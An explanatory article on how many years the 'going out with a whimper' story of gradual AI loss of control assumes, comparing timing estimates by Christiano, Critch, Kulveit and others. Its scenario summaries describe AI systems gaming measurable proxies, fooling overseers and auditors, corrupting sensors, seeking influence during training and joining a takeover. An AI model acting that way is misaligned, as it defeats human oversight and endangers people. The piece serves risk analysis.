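# How many years the "going out with a whimper" story of AI loss of control assumes

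## The story, its six steps, and three ways to measure its length

"Going out with a whimper" is a scenario in which humanity gradually loses control of its future, without a battle. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described it in March 2019 in Part I of a blog post, *What failure looks like*. Firms, police forces and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets. The targets stop matching what people wanted, and eventually nobody can control where society is heading. Christiano thought this was more likely than the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise.

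Other writers have since told similar stories. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose their influence over society's main systems without any single transformative advance in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the outcome as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly cease to serve human interests. Words like "gradual" and "slowly" don't specify the number of years, which matters because a society with forty years to notice a bad target is in a very different position from one with two.

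### Getting what you can measure

Christiano begins with the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether an attempt succeeded. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. So trial and error favours goals that people can measure easily over short periods. That was true before AI, and machine learning widens the advantage by letting people search a huge number of possible strategies for whatever scores best.

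One pair of goals he contrasts is reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime. Reported crime is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reported and actual crime move together up to a point, since a police force that catches burglars lowers both. But a force can also lower the reported figure by discouraging complaints, and a search that selects only for a lower figure won't favor preventing crime over discouraging complaints.

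Human institutions have already taken the dishonest route. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) discusses CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its numbers affect officers' promotion and pay. In New York, reported crime was down 80% in one year, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. Clarke thinks CompStat made cities much safer at first, but that the pressure on the numbers may later have left them less safe than they would have been without it.

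Christiano expects the same pattern in firms and in lawmaking. Profit serves as a measure of value to consumers until the easiest way to raise it is to manipulate consumers and capture regulators. Lawmakers optimize legislation to look responsive, which eventually makes it harder for people to see the problems.

In the comments on *What failure looks like* (2019), Tobias Baumann, a researcher on long-term risks, asked roughly why AI should make things worse if people chase bad targets anyway. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of methods of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". He agreed that this is not a necessary feature of AI in general. The story therefore assumes that researchers have failed to make AI systems that try to do what people want, and that the systems stay much better at pursuing measurable goals than other goals.

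### The six steps

Christiano wrote Part I as continuous description. The division into six steps is this reference's own, but each step is based on a phrase in the post.

In the first step, deployment, Christiano expects people across society to "harness this power by constructing proxies for what we care about". For example, a police department might buy a system that assigns patrols and handles complaints, and judge it by reported crime. If only one department did this, the problem would be local, so the story requires courts, firms, ministries and schools to do something similar.

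The next step is divergence: "over time those proxies will come apart". Raising the proxy stops serving the goal it stands for, or begins to harm it. In the city with the new system, reported burglaries keep falling but actual burglaries don't. The reported figure alone can't reveal the change, so somebody has to get a second measurement, as the interviewers did with New York's officers.

In the repair step, people notice the problems and respond to them. Christiano describes this as "recognizing them, improving the proxies, and imposing ad-hoc restrictions", and he thinks it works at first. The city might add a survey of crime victims to the target, or forbid the system to contact people who complain. As long as repair keeps up with divergence, the story goes no further, possibly for good, so much of the disagreement about duration is about this step.

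The stall ends when people no longer understand the system. As it grows more complex, they can judge it only by its results, and fixing it becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly". So they automate repair as well. A second AI system searches for better measures of crime, and people have to score that system too, most likely on something easy to measure, such as how safe residents say they feel. Christiano allows that these higher-level targets may run over longer timescales, but they have the same problem as the original ones, and fewer people can see it.

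A society is dependent on AI systems when no firm or state acting alone would accept the losses from switching them off. Christiano writes that states that put on the brakes "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Clarke also points to the loss of human skills, since societies will probably close most medical and law schools if AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers. He compares the situation to electricity. If research showed that using electricity would make the far future worse, he would expect people to look for modifications to the grid and try to undermine the research, and he thinks they would be unlikely to give electricity up.

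The last step is loss of control, at which "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory". Joint attempts at repair now fail too, because millions of systems are optimizing for targets that the repair would disturb. For example, a campaign to replace the policing system would cause complaints, and the system's only function is to keep complaints down. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the same end in terms of delegation. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", those employees are collectively much more powerful than the people, and almost everyone doing anything in the world does not want the change reversed.

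The six steps don't follow a strict order. A hospital may depend on a system that its doctors still fully understand, and policing may have reached the fourth step while schools are at the first. Because the steps overlap, the length of the story can't be found by estimating the length of each step and adding them up.

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes one way the story could end. Training searches over a vast number of policies (ways of behaving) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence, so training might keep it without anyone knowing. Christiano does not claim to know how often this would happen. Such systems would stay useful and innocuous until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster would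 then set off a cascade of failures. He calls this "going out with a bang", a "rapid phase transition" out of the world of Part I. In a quieter version, military leaders would issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. Either way, a process that had been going on for years could finish in days.

### Where the clock starts and stops

How long the story takes depends on which events mark its beginning and end, and there are at least three defensible beginnings.

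If we measure from the first harmful proxies, the story began before machine learning mattered. In a comment on the post, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked whether Part I was a forecast or an account of current events. He wrote that the problems it describes were already bad before machine learning existed and have become much worse with it.

The wide deployment of AI is a later starting point, but it is vague. Christiano refers to "reasonably broad deployment", while Clarke takes him to mean that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy, a much higher bar.

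The latest possible starting point is the moment when people can no longer evaluate the systems. Christiano's remarks suggest a late start. He told Carl Shulman, a researcher who had criticized how the post presented its ending, that Part I describes the last moments in which people could have done something to avoid doom, and that this period could look brief to an onlooker.

One way to date the end of the story is by the point of no return, the moment after which people could not regain control even if they agreed to try. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people planning ahead should care about the date when it becomes too late to change direction, which may fall years before any AI holds visible political power. He adds that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, in which case the "point" is a period.

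Kokotajlo's version is also looser than the definition above. He counts it as too late once the people working on AI risk can no longer reduce it much, even if the obstacle is political, with the systems making so much money that nobody will agree to slow down. This is closer to dependence than to the point of no return, because the world could still recover if enough governments changed their minds. Between Kokotajlo's date and the point of no return, a treaty would work but unilateral restraint would not.

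The other choice is to date the story by a visible catastrophe, but the whimper story may never contain one. Christiano doubts there will be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong, since people really will be getting richer for a while. Shulman objected that such language hides where the trajectory leads, which is to AI systems controlling the means of force, and Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. In practice, anyone who dates the story by its visible catastrophe is dating Part II, or something like it.

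Some invented dates show how much the story's length depends on how it is measured. Suppose a country adopts harmful crime targets in year 0. AI systems run most of its institutions by year 30, people lose the ability to evaluate them in year 36, the point of no return passes in year 38, and the police openly ignore a government order in year 43.

| Clock starts at | Years to point of no return | Years to visible catastrophe |
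|---|---|---|
| First harmful proxies (year 0) | 38 | 43 |
| Wide AI deployment (year 30) | 8 | 13 |
| People can no longer evaluate the systems (year 36) | 2 | 7 |

Somebody who says the story takes decades and somebody who says it takes a couple of years might agree about every event in it.

### Years, cycles and growth

Once the story's start and end are fixed, its length can be measured in three ways. The first is calendar time, which sets the schedule for elections and school terms. The second is the number of feedback cycles, where one cycle is a round of acting, measuring the result and adjusting. The third is the amount of economic change between the start and the end. At today's pace the three rise together, so the choice of measure seems to matter little, but it matters if AI speeds up some processes and not others.

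If ten years of change happened in one, an economy that normally grows by 3% a year would grow by about 34% in that year. That is a decade measured by economic change, but one year by the calendar. The number of feedback cycles depends on whose cycles they are. A city council that reviews its crime targets annually would hold one review instead of ten, and a police department that goes over its statistics every week would hold 52 meetings instead of 520. Software that reassigns patrols every hour would make 8,760 rounds of adjustments in the year, and its owners could run it faster. Divergence can therefore proceed at the software's pace, while any repair that needs the council gets only one attempt that year.

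*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, calls this "asymmetric acceleration". If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. But people don't think or learn faster because technology does, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. It would be as if everybody had lived through a century of actual technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Forethought grants that AI advisers might help significantly, but still expects the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decisions.

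Arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, also depend on the choice of endpoints and units. "Fast" and "slow" describe the length of that period, but people measure it in incompatible ways. Under Christiano's economic test, as AI Impacts reports it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so each calendar year brings nearly six years' worth of ordinary 3% growth. A one-year doubling equals about twenty-three years of ordinary growth. The decade-in-a-year example falls between the two, with output doubling roughly every 2.3 years.

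Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, instead counts the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The same history would have a shorter takeoff if he started counting at 50%. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in one calendar year. The length of a takeoff can depend on the measure used. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world where AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative, so the takeoff is slow in technology and fast in GDP.

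None of these figures directly measures the length of the whimper story. Proxies can do harm without human-level AI, so the story can begin long before takeoff, and people could pass the point of no return partway through takeoff. The two lengths are still connected. Christiano notes that broad deployment becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster, and that if takeoff were fast enough, the same basic problems would play out inside a single AI lab, without involving the police department or its crime figures.

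## What the authors say about how long it takes

*What failure looks like* gives no figure for how long the whole process takes. Christiano uses "eventually" six times in Part I, and elsewhere he writes that things happen "gradually", "over time" or "for a while". He comes closest to a number in the introduction, where he writes that fast progress makes the problems worse but he is scared "even if we have several years".

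He doesn't specify what those several years would cover. The sentence is about how fast AI improves, so he probably means the length of takeoff, not the time it takes a police department to drift away from preventing crime. He also seems to have considered several years fairly slow, though someone who read the phrase "slow-rolling catastrophe" a few lines earlier could easily be thinking of several decades.

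### The last year or two

Christiano conceded to Carl Shulman in the comments that Part I was "misleading" about time. He expected AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, the point at which AI-driven technological change becomes explosively fast. He thought things would probably get worse quickly once people could no longer steer events, so the period Part I describes could look "pretty brief".

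His example was a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects most of a star's energy. If there is one in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone really cares what happened during 2048–2049. He thought the most misleading sentence was the last one in Part I, which looks back from a time when humanity has spread through the stars. A reader could take it to mean that the decline lasts for centuries.

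Christiano chose the hypothetical years 2048 and 2049 to illustrate how little the period might matter to people afterwards. Taken literally, they make the period about two years long. People can still act during this time, so it should include the final attempts at repair and much of the loss of understanding. It probably excludes most of deployment, since Christiano assumes that institutions already use AI fairly widely.

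Later in the exchange Christiano estimated a different interval. He agreed with Shulman that a robot takeover would follow "shortly later in objective time", and for the gap he suggested "perhaps you have O(year)". This informally means on the order of a year, which could be eight months or three years. He added that the exact length depends mostly on how early things go off the rails.

This interval starts when things have already gone wrong and ends when machines take over. In the invented country of the previous section, it runs roughly from year 38, when the point of no return passes, to year 43, when the police openly ignore an order. Christiano's estimate would shorten those five years to about one. It doesn't cover the first 38 years, so quoting "O(year)" as the length of the whimper story leaves out nearly all of it.

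He also expected people to avoid the most overt failures, such as AI systems killing people, "for a long subjective time". At the decade-in-a-year pace, that could still be a short calendar time, because a society could go through ten years' worth of apparently successful AI safety measures in one year.

All of this comes from replies in a comment thread, and the hedge "perhaps" is Christiano's own. Shulman doubted that the in-between period would last at all, which bears on whether the story has time to happen.

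### From a "kind of weird" world to the singularity

In April 2021 Christiano published a more detailed version, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what people want. In the story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He guessed that the story sat at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, and didn't present it as his forecast.

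The story opens with a boom. Machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, and it designs robots and new machine learning systems. Builders put up chip plants at unprecedented speed, and the US defense establishment fears that falling even a few years behind China would make the US irrelevant. At this stage people still more or less understand what is going on.

Then people lose the ability to judge the AI systems' plans. Nobody can tell whether a factory design makes a sensible trade between cost and quality. Arguments about investments depend on claims about the economy's direction over the next six months, and those claims seem alien to investors. So people judge the plans by results, such as whether their account balances rise.

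Judging AI systems by results leads to failures that people can still repair. For example, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, or a factory colludes with its auditors to produce a great fourth-quarter report with no revenue behind it. Owners respond by penalizing the systems for any fraud discovered later, so training favors plans that still look clean next year. In this version, people therefore lose much of their understanding before they make most of the repairs.

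Society then comes to depend on AI, and Christiano compares it to passengers on a train that is going too fast to jump off and "accelerating noticeably every month". People could still shut everything down and let the factories sit idle while experts worked out what the factories do, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. A treaty could still work at this stage, so the point of no return comes later.

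The rest of the story has no time cues as specific as these, and Christiano doesn't say how long any of its stages lasts. Cities need automated defenses against drones, and regulators trace attacks to those responsible using methods that people don't understand. People have excellent AI tutors, but their education moves "glacially" compared with the automated world. For a time, watchdogs give warnings that lead to real changes, but eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones. Finally, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors that would have recorded a disaster, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene.

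The earlier cues don't give lengths either. Six months is how far ahead the investment forecasts go, "next year" is how long a plan has to stay clean, and "every month" describes the acceleration. But steady acceleration implies that the later stages take less time than the amount of change in them would suggest. If "noticeably" means the pace of change rises by 5% a month, then over three years it would increase almost sixfold, and more than half of all the change would come in the last twelve months.

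Christiano estimates a total only at the end, in a list of ways to vary the story. He guesses that the time from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity is "in the 3-30 year ballpark". The story assumes about three years, which he says feels a bit fast to him.

Much of the tenfold range is a matter of definition. Christiano says the answer depends largely on where one draws the line for "kind of weird". Someone who draws it when AI starts running warehouses will get a longer interval than someone who waits for factories that nobody understands, even if they expect the same events on the same dates. The rest depends on what is technically possible and on politics, including whether competition between the US and China leads to very fast adoption. Christiano also thought the speed affects how dangerous the story is.

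This estimate of 3 to 30 years runs until the singularity, and people would presumably pass the point of no return before then. If so, the whimper story takes less time, counted from the same starting point. The difference depends on the gap between losing control and the singularity, and the story doesn't include a figure for that gap.

### From useful AI to obsolete people

Christiano gave a narrower range on AXRP later that year, with clearer milestones. His best guess was that it would take one to five years to go from AI systems effectively doubling human productivity to their making human labor essentially obsolete, and he used three years as an example. He thought this was relatively long by the standards of people who worry about alignment. He guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on the subject, would see a good chance of it taking only one month.

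He starts from the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system, which halves in roughly a year rather than a decade. That makes little difference while AI is a small part of the economy, because running twice as many neural networks in self-driving cars hardly raises total output. Once AI systems can substitute for workers and researchers, doubling their number is more like doubling the number of people.

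Christiano illustrated the result with a deliberately crude model, in which people and AI systems are interchangeable and total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output grows by a couple of percent a year, and AI output grows by about 100% a year. For example, if the two start out equal, so that AI has doubled the total, and human output grows by 3% a year, people produce 34% of everything after one year, 12% after three years and 3.5% after five. These figures are close to Christiano's range, partly because the model assumes that AI output doubles every year. He called perfect interchangeability very unrealistic and accepted that there would be bottlenecks, but he didn't think there would be enough of them to stretch the transition into decades.

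Christiano was much less certain about when the transition would start than about how long it would take. In 2021 he saw a 5% to 10% chance of a world transformed in this way within ten years, perhaps 25% within twenty and 50% within forty. The length of the transition doesn't depend on those odds, since AI could double productivity much sooner than he expected and still take one to five years to make human labor obsolete.

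Obsolescence also differs from loss of control, since a retired factory owner who does no work can still sell the factory. But by the time people produce 3.5% of output, switching off the machines would eliminate almost all output, so people would depend on them almost completely. The one-to-five-year estimate is therefore most informative about how quickly dependence deepens.

It fits less easily with what Christiano said in the same interview about fixing poorly aligned systems. He expected a "fairly long period" in which these systems do a lot of useful work and people correct them by judging them over longer periods. If a system earns a good score by fooling its owner for a week, the owner starts to penalize anything that looks fishy within a month. Christiano then imagined systems that aim for a good performance review three or five years ahead.

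If a target covers three years, its owner may need three years to find out that it has gone wrong, so a five-year transition has room for one such discovery. Either people do most of this repair before AI has doubled productivity, or they use three-year targets that they have never seen fail. Forecasts could shorten the wait. In the 2021 story, training data about past frauds is enough to steer the systems away from plans that people would eventually recognize as fraud. But this works best for frauds that resemble past ones, and Christiano said on AXRP that he worried about failures on a longer timescale than any that people have observed.

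Neither estimate covers the spread of AI from a small industry to most of the economy. In a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a catastrophe that comes only after extremely broad deployment, when AI systems write most code, do most trades, run most investment firms and would fight any war. He said it wasn't clear how far away this world was, but that with one doubling a year it doesn't take that long to go from billions of dollars of economic impact to trillions. At that rate, going from one billion to one trillion would take ten doublings, or ten years. That figure is arithmetic on his example, and he didn't offer it as a forecast.

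In the talk, Christiano gave no figure for how long people would take to lose control once AI is everywhere. The ending he describes is closer to Part II than to the whimper story. Each AI system behaves well as long as the others would stop a takeover, and joins in once a takeover looks likely to succeed, perhaps during a war. The switch could be quick even after decades of deployment.

### Companies that stop needing people

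Andrew Critch, a researcher on existential risk from AI, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano's longer story. Christiano wrote that the two were similar in many ways. A robust agent-agnostic process keeps going no matter who carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant keeps going even if one member wanders off. Critch's main example is competitive pressure to produce.

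In Critch's slow version, companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. "Within a few years", software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies. This is the only timeframe in the slow version, and it covers the replacement of workers inside the web. Critch doesn't say how long the web takes to form, how long people then take to realize that they can't stop it, or how long the companies take to use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

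The fast version takes somewhat more than a year. On Day 1 a company releases a digital currency and free software for automated bargaining, which developers use to build organizations that run themselves. Five of these exist by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60. By Day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. Within six months they have begun to build mines and well-defended facilities, and by the end of the first year their robots are putting up 100,000 free houses a day. Early in the second year they start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Over the following months people become certain that the organizations' goals are incompatible with human survival, and by then nobody can stop them.

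The physical part of this timetable depends on factories that take about six hours to assemble and then each produce five more a day. If none of them ran out of materials, one factory would become more than a million in eight days. Critch explicitly takes no position on whether this could really happen so fast, and he asks readers not to focus on the speed because he thinks the same competitive pressure would operate at any pace. His timetable is therefore weak evidence of how long the process would take, though it shows which events would have to speed up for the story to fit into a year or so.

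Critch's stories also lack some of the steps that could make the whimper story slow. In Christiano's version, people set a target, find out that it is failing and replace it, perhaps many times. Critch's companies aim at production from the start, and the attempts to fix things come mostly from regulators, who can't keep up. His stories end with "collective certainty" that something has gone wrong, while Christiano doubted that people would all agree on this at any single point.

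### Accounts in which it has already begun

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Zvi Mowshowitz traced the problems back to before machine learning, which would start the story earlier. He wrote that what Part I describes "seems like what is happening now, and has been for a while". He thought that by 2019 civilization had little ability left to get anything that a short feedback loop can't measure.

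Mowshowitz gave no dates, but if the problems were bad before machine learning was widely used, we can infer that the first harmful proxies were probably at work decades before 2019. Divergence can be decades old in many institutions while people are still able to replace the targets, and Mowshowitz didn't claim that the point of no return had passed. His account implies that the early part of the story is long, but not that the late part is any longer than the year or two Christiano had in mind.

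Another commenter, Donald Hobson, thought that society had begun adapting to trial-and-error AI more recently, with self-driving cars, for example. He expected any problem to develop slowly. A system told to cut reported crime might make the report forms longer, but people would quickly notice and patch the problem. The system would need many such rounds to find a trick that escaped notice. Gathering data and checking reliability would slow deployment further. Hobson didn't estimate the number of years either, and he warned that a superintelligence could arrive at any time and make the whole process irrelevant.

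David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Jan Kulveit and others, also thinks the process has started. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said that gradual disempowerment was "happening in a few small ways already". He expects it to continue for a while, until machines make up much of the military or people have much less connection to the state. He thinks a faster loss of power, such as a coup, will probably follow. In that case, the long early stage would be harder to date than the short final one. He added that people could lose a similar amount of control through business as usual, without a fast ending.

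In the paper, Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how many years the process would take. They argue from incentives, which could operate over five years or fifty. They observe that economies, cultures and states can change radically "in a matter of years", as when governments seize property or revoke rights. As a slower example, they write that investment in public education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. Neither example is a forecast for AI, but together they show that "gradual" change could take a few years or a few generations.

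Kulveit and colleagues also describe a different mechanism from Christiano's. They think people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked, because states and companies would no longer need human workers, taxpayers or soldiers. People might then have no faulty target to find and fix. The process would take the time needed to replace people in those roles, plus however long their existing votes and property kept protecting them.

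Some of the older and related work they cite gives more of a hint about timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002, well before Christiano's post, that a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes human values might take "relatively long" to play out. He thought it could still matter for policy, because early choices might determine whether society takes that path. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, as Kulveit and colleagues quote it, is a "boiling frog scenario" in which many AI-related harms, including security vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures, slowly weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Unlike the whimper story, it needs a trigger and doesn't rest on a single mechanism such as failing proxies, which makes it more like Part I followed by Part II.

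Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 post by Critch that gives dates. He saw a 50% chance that, after AGI (AI about as capable as people in all areas) was developed, people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last human deaths between 2040 and 2050.

The decade from 2030 to 2040 may mostly reflect uncertainty about when people cede control, so the dates don't necessarily describe a process that takes ten or twenty years. The interval would be eighteen years if people ceded control in 2031 and the last deaths came in 2049, but only two if those dates were 2039 and 2041. Ten years is a reasonable reading of what Critch expected, because the midpoints of the two windows are ten years apart, but he didn't state a duration. The interval also ends at extinction, which could come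 long after the point of no return.

The estimates cover periods with different start and end points, so they conflict much less than they appear to from the raw numbers alone. The short ones start when AI is already powerful or humans are already losing control, and none of the explicit figures covers all six steps.

| Text | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Explicit or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
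| *What failure looks like*, the post | AI pursues measurable goals across society | People lose influence over society's trajectory | No figure | Neither |
| Christiano's Dyson sphere example (2019) | Last period in which people could act | Shortly before 2050 | About 2 years | Inferred from hypothetical dates |
| Christiano's "O(year)" reply (2019) | Things have gone off the rails | Robot takeover | Of the order of a year | Explicit |
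| Mowshowitz's comment (2019) | Before machine learning was in use | Still under way in 2019 | Decades | Inferred from "for a while" |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | "Kind of weird" world | Singularity | 3 to 30 years; about 3 in the story | Explicit |
| AXRP interview with Christiano | AI has doubled human productivity | Human labor is obsolete | 1 to 5 years | Explicit |
| Christiano's 2023 talk, deployment | AI has an impact of one billion dollars | AI has an impact of one trillion dollars | About 10 years | Inferred from one doubling a year |
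| Christiano's 2023 talk, takeover | AI is in use almost everywhere | People lose control | No figure | Neither |
| Critch's slow story (2021) | Production web has formed | Machines have replaced workers at most of its companies | "A few years" | Explicit, for this part only |
| Critch's fast story (2021) | Release of the bargaining software | Nobody can stop the automated organizations | Somewhat over a year | Inferred from the story's calendar |
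| Critch's 2024 post, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* | People cede control, mostly 2030–2040 | Last human deaths, 2040–2050 | Roughly 10 years | Inferred from the midpoints |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI begins to displace people | Permanent loss of human influence | No figure | Neither |
| Duvenaud on 80,000 Hours | Already begun | Probably a coup or similar event | "For a while", then fast | Explicit, but in words only |
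| Kasirzadeh, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI-related harms begin to accumulate | Irreversible collapse after a trigger | Slow build-up, then collapse | Explicit, but in words only |

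## Whether the story has time to happen

All of these estimates assume that nothing interrupts the whimper story. Some critics say that if AI advances quickly, something more abrupt will happen first. Others say that if it advances slowly, people will notice that the targets are failing and replace them.

The story could still happen even if both groups are right. Suppose every takeoff shorter than two years ends abruptly, and people fix their targets in every takeoff longer than ten years. The story could then happen in takeoffs of two to ten years. But if people could fix their targets within eighteen months, the story couldn't happen in a takeoff of any length.

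Somebody who says that a slow takeoff leaves time to fix things might mean five years or fifty, because writers define "slow" differently. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If world output doubled between January 2030 and January 2034, and doubled again by January 2035, the takeoff would count as slow by the four-year test, even though output had quadrupled in five years. Nick Bostrom, according to AI Impacts, reserved "slow" for takeoffs of decades or centuries and called those of months or years "moderate".

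### If AI advances quickly

The argument from speed has three premises:

1. The whimper story happens only if AI systems run much of society for a while before people lose control.
2. If AI advances quickly, some system becomes able to seize control before most institutions use AI.
3. A system that can seize control, and has goals people wouldn't endorse, will do so abruptly.
4. So if AI advances quickly, something abrupt happens before the whimper story can.

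Christiano largely accepts the first premise. He writes in *What failure looks like* that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations "start to look more like the caricature" of a single powerful system. He replies that the same basic problems would then occur inside an AI lab.

He doesn't describe what the story would look like there. It might involve a lab that hands its research to AI systems and scores them by how highly the staff rate their results. Deployment would need only one company's decision, which might take a week. Divergence would happen much as it would in a police department, since the systems would get better at producing results that the staff like than at producing true ones. It may happen sooner, because an experiment on a computer can finish in an hour. The staff could still attempt repairs, such as by having a second team rerun a sample of the experiments, and they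 wouldn't have to wait for a city council. But the lab would have few staff, and no voters or journalists would see the problem. The staff would stop understanding the research once the systems produced more of it than they could check, which could happen even if no court or hospital uses AI.

Dependence and loss of control don't carry over as easily to a single lab. A government could shut the lab without closing any hospitals. The lab's managers might refuse to stop because they fear a rival, but then only one company is dependent. AI systems that run a laboratory can't gradually gain control of a country that way. They would have to seize it, or the lab would have to release them widely, and a fast takeoff was supposed to leave no time for broad deployment.

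So the story still includes divergence, repair and loss of understanding when it is set in a lab. In his reply, Christiano keeps his account of what goes wrong when people train AI on measurable goals, but gives up the gradual loss of control over society. Someone who doubts only that the loss would be gradual can accept everything he says about the lab.

The second premise is that some system could seize control before most institutions use AI. Christiano doubts this mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. In *Takeoff speeds* he therefore expected somebody to build slightly worse AI first, and thought that it would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as with the better AI. He expected that by the time anybody had a system that could overpower everyone else, many others would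 have systems nearly as good.

This shows that weaker systems would exist, but not that hospitals and courts would have had time to adopt them. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how a takeoff can be gradual in technology but sudden in GDP. Growth figures can also understate adoption. A police department that lets AI handle complaints has taken a step into the whimper story while adding almost nothing to world output. The order of invention therefore doesn't settle whether the story has time to happen. The premise is most convincing for takeoffs of weeks or months, when most institutions couldn't adopt anything.

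Whether a capable system would act abruptly depends on how badly alignment has failed. Christiano told Shulman, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, that in the most likely failures people can still build AI systems that help defend them from other AI systems. Most plausible ways of corrupting the sensors people rely on involve intermediate stages, when a weaker AI could recognize hints of corruption and give the system a low score. This could delay an overt seizure of power, but it would probably work less well in a very fast takeoff, where the weaker AI may be far behind the one it is checking.

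The whimper story can also end abruptly, if the abrupt event comes late enough. In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), Christiano wrote that the whimper "may ultimately transition into something abrupt", unless people are too disorganized to put up a fight. He thought such disorganization was fairly likely in the cases that end in catastrophe. The objection works only if the abrupt event comes while people are still in control. If they had already lost control, a takeover would be Part II following Part I.

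### If AI advances slowly

Tom Davidson argues from the other direction in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. By the time people can see a coup or an AI takeover coming, it may be too late to respond. A gradual loss of influence lets people study the problem as it plays out and respond much more effectively than they could today. He concludes that people should leave most of the work until then. Spelled out, the argument is:

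1. If AI advances slowly, failing targets do noticeable harm while people can still replace them.
2. People who notice the harm will act against it, even at some cost.
3. With AI systems to help, they will fix targets faster than new ones fail.
4. So if AI advances slowly, people correct the problem and the story ends at repair.

In an exchange under his 2021 post, Ngo, a researcher on AI risk, gave Christiano a reason to believe the first premise. Developers train an AI system on feedback they can collect cheaply and in bulk. After deployment, other people examine what it has done, using slower and far more expensive methods. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people working full-time for many years, to study the effects of the most powerful systems. A policing system trained on weekly complaint figures has had no practice at fooling researchers who conduct a long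 study of actual crime. It could learn by trial and error, but each trial would take as long as the study, so a one-year study would allow only ten trials in a decade.

Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be much smaller. Developers want systems that still look good a year later, so they will look for ways to train for that. He thought it was quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. Developers could also train a model to predict what the later evaluators will say. If training already covers tasks that last from one second to one month, it spans six orders of magnitude, and extending it to two years adds only about one more.

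He gave a simplified example in which developers train on people's judgments after one week and evaluate after one year, but care about the judgment after a hundred years. Even then, he put a significant probability on getting systems that work over one year but not indefinitely. In that case, the annual evaluations would keep finding no problem. If the harm takes ten years to show, nobody would see it during a five-year takeoff, but people could see it with twenty years left in a thirty-year takeoff. The premise is therefore much more likely to hold in Bostrom's slow takeoff than in Christiano's.

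Christiano and Ngo didn't settle this. Christiano thought it was close to 50/50 whether consequences over usefully long periods would be too expensive to train on. Ngo became much more sympathetic to the argument, and Christiano said his 2019 story was quite likely unrealistic in a bunch of ways.

### Whether people would act

Ngo's post starts from the default expectations that a new technology's benefits usually outweigh its harms, and that when people find some use of it is bad for humanity, they stop it. He granted that the second is less reliable, but he expected unprecedented support for preventing a slow-rolling catastrophe because he thought its harm would be unprecedented too.

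Competition is the obvious reason people might carry on after seeing the harm, but Ngo doubted that it would be strong enough. Voters scrutinize laws so little that politicians face no pressure to optimize them ruthlessly for reelection. The biggest technology companies have hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, and governments already regulate finance, healthcare and education to prevent much smaller risks. Ngo could imagine companies pursuing every possible gain in efficiency if technology in general stagnated. Stagnation would also give them time to collect the data that trial and error needs. But fast progress in AI opens up new sources of growth and makes old data obsolete. If he is right, trial and error may work well only in a world that changes too slowly for people to lose track of it.

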